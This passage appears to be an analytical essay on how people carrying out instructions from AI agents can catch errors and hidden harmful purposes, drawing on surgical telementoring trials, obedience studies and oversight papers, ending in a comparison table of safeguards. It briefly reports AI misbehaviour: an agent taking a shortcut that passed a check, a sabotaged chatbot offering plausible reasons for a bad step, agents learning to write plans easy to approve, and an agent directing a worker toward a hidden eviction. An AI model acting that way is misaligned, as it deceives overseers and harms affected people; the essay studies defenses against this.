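The novice corpsmen on the *Mercy* were unusual. Augestad, Han and colleagues (2017), reporting for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, say that trainees in surgical telementoring are usually "practicing surgeons" who lack one particular technique. They also expect the mentor to be a recognised authority on the procedure. DuCoin, Redan and colleagues (2026), in *Defined Protocols Help Ensure Surgical Telementoring Is Safe, Scalable*, add that the mentor should be licensed and still practising, and that the patient should explicitly consent. The surgeon in the room makes the decisions and stays responsible for the operation, so the remote surgeon is more of an adviser than a director. As a practising surgeon, the trainee also knows enough to disagree with the advice.

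*Training in endocrine surgery* (Gimm, Barczyński and colleagues, 2019) describes a surgeon in Melbourne who was learning to remove the adrenal gland by keyhole surgery through the patient's back. An overseas surgeon who had done this more than 200 times guided her over Skype, and a colleague who had done it 12 times came from another state to attend. Her first three patients had no complications and went home after one night. Gimm and colleagues say that a learner in this position must be able to finish the operation by another technique if complications arise or the technology fails.

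Executors can also refuse an instruction more easily if they know another technique. A surgeon who distrusts the mentor's instruction can go back to a method she knows, but a novice halfway through the same operation can only follow the mentor or abandon the patient.

Sometimes the mentor has to take over, and an AI without a body would have to send someone else to do it. Augestad and colleagues describe an early trial of 34 gallbladder removals in which the surgeon needed no help in 68% of cases and spoken advice in 26%. In the other two cases, the mentor had to come to the operating theatre and finish the operation.

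### Pause, draw, confirm, proceed

*Evaluating the Role of Surgical Telementoring in the Acquisition of Surgical Skills* (Butt, Trichet and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for SURGTEACH, a small trial at two hospitals in northern Norway. Ten surgical residents each perform five keyhole gallbladder removals within three days. Half the residents have a remote mentor and half have a mentor in the room. The researchers expect to submit the results in January 2027.

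The remote mentor watches through the keyhole camera and talks to the resident over a headset. When the anatomy needs clarifying, the mentor says an agreed stop word and the resident pauses. The system captures a still image, and the mentor draws lines, circles or arrows on it. The operation continues only after the resident confirms that the drawing is clear. Drawing on a still image should prevent mistakes like the one in Maryland, where the trainer's green dot drifted from the artery to the duct as he spoke.

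The conversation during a pause has six steps:

1. **Stop.** The mentor halts the operation to get the resident's full attention.
2. **Identify.** The mentor asks the resident to name the problem or the structure in question.
3. **Explain.** The mentor gives the reason for the next action.
4. **Instruct.** The mentor says how to do it.
5. **Check.** The resident repeats the instruction and confirms being ready.
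6. **Assess.** After the resident's attempt, the mentor decides whether the resident can continue or the surgeon on site should take over.

Most of this guards against execution errors, but the second step could also expose an instruction error. The resident names the structure before hearing the instruction, so if the two of them disagree about which tube is which, they can find out before anybody cuts. An experienced surgeon also stands at the table holding the camera and speaks up only if the patient's safety requires it.

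An agent could easily follow the same script, for example by asking the handyman which flat he thinks each pipe feeds before telling him which valve to close. The surgeon at the table would be much harder to copy. The handyman would also need a stop word to halt the agent, whereas in SURGTEACH the mentor uses it to halt the resident.

The trial won't show which of these safeguards works. The remote group gets the six steps and a structured coaching session after each operation, and the other group gets neither, so any difference between them could come from the coaching. The protocol also doesn't have mentors give wrong instructions on purpose.

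### Teaching the reason for each step

An executor who knows why a step is necessary can check the instruction against that reason, so teaching the reasons should help executors notice errors, which is usually the weakest part of their oversight. *From Following to Understanding* tested a light version of this. Sixteen beginners made pour-over coffee and assembled a simple circuit by following text in an augmented-reality headset. For one of the two tasks, the headset also showed short questions that challenged a step, linked it to the result or asked what would happen if something were different. Participants could select words in the instructions to get more information.

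Participants who saw the questions scored 0.66 standard deviations higher on a quiz about the task and looked up about 69% more information. They also succeeded at the task more often (about 95% of the time, compared with 69%), but with so few people this difference could be chance. In the circuit task, they rated their own understanding at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for those who didn't see the questions. This may be a benefit, since people who are less sure they understand have more reason to ask.

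The study doesn't show that the questions would help anyone catch a wrong instruction, because the researchers didn't test any. Participants rated their trust in the instructions at 4.94 out of 5 for the coffee and 4.5 for the circuit. Two said they had never doubted the instructions until the task failed.

Explanations also take time and attention. When the researchers tested different kinds of questions on nine other people, most disliked being told to pause and reflect, and one called it "a bit bossy". The shorter questions in the main study bothered few people, but even those would be out of place when a dispatcher is trying to get a caller to start CPR.

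A more serious objection is that the explanation comes from the same AI as the instruction. If the agent has the wrong plan of the building, it will explain why to turn the wrong valve just as clearly as it would for the right one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that explanations can be incorrect and can anchor people, pulling their judgement towards the system's answer. The sabotaged security chatbot did something like this when it gave a sensible-sounding reason for running two antivirus programs.

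Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the AI's. This would help a plumber, but a novice has no view to record and would first need to be taught by someone other than the agent, for example through a short course run by the marketplace. Such a course is hard to justify for a single errand.

### Saying what the job is for and who is asking

If the agent had to tell the handyman that he was closing the valve to make a tenant leave, the handyman could see the problem without knowing anything about plumbing. Knowing the purpose also helps him catch honest mistakes. If he knows he is there to stop a flood in Flat A, he can check whether the water has stopped and reopen the valve if it hasn't.

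Since the agent may lie about the purpose or not know it, it would be better for the owner to state it under their own name and for the marketplace to keep the statement. A false statement would then at least be evidence against the owner. Giving the handyman a way to check, such as the tenant's phone number, would be better still. Both measures would reduce privacy, since tenants may not want strangers to have their number and businesses may not want to explain their plans to everyone they hire for an afternoon.

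The executor should also know that the director is an AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes showing people a consent screen that describes an agent's reputation, capabilities, permissions and degree of autonomy. A worker who reads that an agent acts without supervision learns that perhaps no human has thought about the job.

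Nobody has shown that telling workers they are dealing with an AI would make them better at telling good jobs from bad ones. It could make them refuse more jobs of every kind, just as people were more willing to quit a harmless task for a robot than for a human. Telling them still seems worthwhile, because a worker who knows can ask to speak to the person responsible for the AI.

### Somebody else to ask

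An independent expert can compare an instruction with a standard that didn't come from the director. In Rank and Jacobson's experiment, most nurses refused to give an overdose when they knew the drug and could consult their colleagues. Having someone to ask may help an executor refuse a bad instruction as well as notice it, since it is easier to say no to a doctor or an AI when a colleague agrees.

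For the handyman, the expert could be a plumber reached by phone, but the call might cost more than the job, since jobs on RentAHuman typically paid $25. A second AI would be much cheaper, but Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture", in which many agents depend on the same few models and so fail together. A second model that received the same outdated plan would probably choose the same wrong valve. Whoever gives the second opinion needs separate information, such as a photograph of the pipes.

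Even a good plumber wouldn't detect the eviction if the handyman asked only about stopcocks. The person consulted has to know about whatever is wrong, and in that case the tenant is the one who does.

Software that watches the executor work is no substitute for an expert, because it checks the executor rather than the AI giving the instructions. *RegulAR* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that converts written instructions into a map of which steps depend on which others. Every five seconds, it compares recent images from the wearer's headset with this map. It warns the wearer about skipped steps, substitutions, unnecessary additions and slips, such as pouring something into the wrong container.

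Twelve people made a scented candle and microwaved scrambled eggs, using RegulAR for one task and a simpler assistant without the map for the other. RegulAR detected about four-fifths of 109 deviations and raised 26 false alarms. Participants felt it helped them recognise errors much better than the simpler assistant did (6.1 out of 7 against 4.0). However, half noticed delays, and some warnings came too late to be useful.

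RegulAR uses the instructions as its standard of correctness, so it won't warn a cook who follows a wrong recipe and may warn one who sensibly departs from it. The same software in the handyman's headset would help him close the valve the agent chose, whether or not it was the right one.

The simpler assistant in this study also gave a wrong instruction by accident. It lost track of what had happened and kept telling one participant to add milk that was already in the mixture. The participant ended up with over-diluted eggs, although they had just poured in the milk and were in a good position to object.

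### Stopping without losing the money

The remedies so far mainly help people notice a problem. A worker who notices one may still carry on because he needs the money, so another remedy is to pay workers who stop and say why. This is meant to make the third premise true, that a person who notices a problem will refuse.

The cost of paying for refusals depends on how well the executor can tell good jobs from bad ones. In the invented example, two executors each received 1,000 instructions, 10 of them bad. The more discerning one refused 3 bad jobs and about 20 good ones. If every job pays $25, paying for those refusals would cost about $575, or 58 cents for each instruction received. The undiscerning one also refused 3 bad jobs, but paying for all 300 of his refusals would cost $7,500. Some people would also refuse jobs just to be paid for doing nothing. Asking for a reason would help, because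 the employer can investigate "the tenant says there's no leak" but not "I don't like basements."

Tomašev and colleagues come close to proposing this. They want contracts that protect both the party assigning the work and the party doing it, including compensation if a task is cancelled. But other parts of their proposal would make refusing more expensive. Whoever accepts a task would have to deposit money first, and an agent that defaults might have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. If the same terms applied to human workers, the handyman could lose money by leaving the valve open. They also want reputation systems that record whether each task succeeded, and a worker might fear a bad record more than the loss of $25.

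Paying a handyman who refuses a job doesn't protect the tenant if the agent can book someone else within the hour, because she still loses her water. The marketplace would also have to suspend any job refused for a serious reason until a person had reviewed it, and show every later applicant that someone had refused and why. This would make the fourth premise true, but it would delay some urgent repairs, such as fixing burst pipes.

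The studies of telementoring, nurses and emergency callers do not test any of this. Some people would probably speak up more if they lost nothing by it, but payment wouldn't have helped the nurses in Hofling's study who trusted the doctor's judgement about the dose.

### Checks before a step that nobody can undo

Most of the surgical trainees in Maryland asked for confirmation before they clipped or cut, and a formal checkpoint makes this habit compulsory. The director has to stop before an irreversible step and get explicit approval, ideally from someone who knows enough to judge the step. This gives the executor more time to notice a mistake and object in time to prevent it.

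Tomašev and colleagues explain why people may need such an interruption. Someone who accepts an authority develops a *zone of indifference*, a range of instructions they carry out without much thought. To counter this, Tomašev and colleagues propose deliberate friction, obstacles that make a person stop and think. Routine tasks would run smoothly, but when the stakes or uncertainty are high, the system would require a justification or require a person to step in.

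The usual objection is that people stop paying attention to checks that are nearly always unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues accept this and compare it to alarm fatigue, in which people become insensitive to constant false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem among users who keep approving an agent's requests. This is a good reason to have few checkpoints, but the agent shouldn't choose them alone, because if it has misunderstood the situation it may not realise that a step is dangerous.

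It is also easy to choose the wrong steps. A rule that applied only to irreversible steps would not cover the handyman closing the stopcock, because anyone can reopen it in a minute, but the tenant may move out for good. The rule would have to depend on what a step is likely to lead to, and judging that requires knowing the plan.

Delay can also cause harm. A ten-second pause before a surgeon cuts does little harm, but in a cardiac arrest it is better to design the instructions carefully beforehand and let the caller follow them immediately.

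### Somebody who sees the whole plan

When no single task reveals the harm, a reviewer needs to see all the tasks together, because a filter that screens one posting at a time will miss it. The reviewer also shouldn't be carrying out the plan or benefiting from it. Mitchell and colleagues make this second point about overseers in general, and it would rule out having the landlord review his own eviction of a tenant.

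In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) show how hard such a review can be, even for experts. For the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether AI agents can do ordinary research tasks. They distinguish three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it while it happens, and steering the agent before it starts.

In the audit example, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. A landlord who checked only whether Flat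 A was empty by March would likewise miss any problem with how it was emptied, because the result would be what he had asked for.

For monitoring, the lead researcher used a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and he could quickly see if something was badly wrong. Subtler errors might not show up. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible. A person can watch a few well-chosen signs more easily than everything an agent does, but needs to know which errors those signs can leave hidden.

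Steering the agent meant deciding how much to tell it in advance. With sparse instructions, it made its own assumptions, some of them wrong. Detailed instructions contained so much of the thinking that the agent's success proved little, and in one small experiment they also made the agent more expensive to run. The landlord has a similar problem, because he can forbid his agent to touch the water supply but can't list every way of making a tenant leave.

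Reviewing a plan thoroughly takes a lot of a skilled reviewer's time. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, and checking their reasoning would have meant reading them all. Asking the agents for a summary would be quicker, but it has the same weakness as asking the agent to explain the valve. A reviewer could reasonably start with the jobs that affect someone who hasn't agreed to them and ask that person, which in the eviction would take one phone call.

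Passi and Singh argue that organisations must also decide who can halt an agent and give that person time, training and authority. A reviewer who discovers the eviction plan but can't cancel the handyman's booking is in much the same position as the handyman.

### Skills that fade with use

Most of these remedies rely on someone who can still judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this ability declines when people rely on AI, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Operators get less practice when an automatic system works well, so they are less prepared when it fails.

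*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites comes from screen work such as programming and essay writing. Some of that evidence is preliminary. Using AI can also build skill, as it did for hospital residents who became faster at heart ultrasound after a few sessions with AI guidance. The effect may depend on whether people are learning to do the work themselves or only approving it. A courier has little skill to lose, but a plumber who spends two years closing whichever valve an agent names might well stop tracing the pipes.

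Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on what its users approve, and tired users approve whatever is easy to read, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to approve without checking carefully.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating people between tasks and regular practice without AI. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest sometimes giving people tasks that an AI could have done, purely to keep their skills up. All of this slows the work, so anyone who adopted AI to save time will be hard to persuade.

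Another remedy is to plant known errors and see whether people catch them. A marketplace could occasionally send a worker a wrong instruction, with someone ready to call it off before it did any harm. The share of these errors he caught would be his hit rate, and the jobs he refused in ordinary work would give his false-alarm rate. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Planting errors could also backfire if a worker assumes that a suspicious instruction is only a test and that somebody will stop him in time.

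### What each arrangement can catch

In this table, "evidence" means someone has observed the effect in similar work, often in a small study. "Argument" means the entry follows only from how the arrangement is supposed to work. No entry in the last column is marked "evidence", because none of these studies hid a harmful purpose from the people doing the work.

| Arrangement | Execution errors | Instruction errors | Hidden harmful purpose |
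|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing, drawing and repeating back | Helps (evidence) | May help if the executor first says what they see (argument) | No help (argument) |
| Teaching the reason for each step | May help (weak evidence) | May help if the reason is sound (argument) | Little help (argument) |
| Stating the purpose and that the director is an AI | Helps if the executor can see the result (argument) | Helps if the executor can see the result (argument) | Helps if the statement is true (argument) |
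| Access to an independent expert | Helps if the expert can see the work (evidence) | Helps (evidence, though the nurses also knew the drug) | Helps only if the expert knows the wider situation (argument) |
| Paid right to stop, with the job suspended | No help (argument) | Helps only someone who has noticed (argument) | Helps only someone who has noticed (argument) |
| Checkpoints before irreversible steps | Helps (argument) | Helps if the approver can judge the step (argument) | Little help if each step looks reversible (argument) |
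| Independent review of the whole plan | Little help (argument) | Helps (weak evidence, from checks on data analysis) | Best chance of detection (argument) |
| Automatic error detection | Helps (evidence) | No help, and may discourage sensible departures (argument) | No help (argument) |
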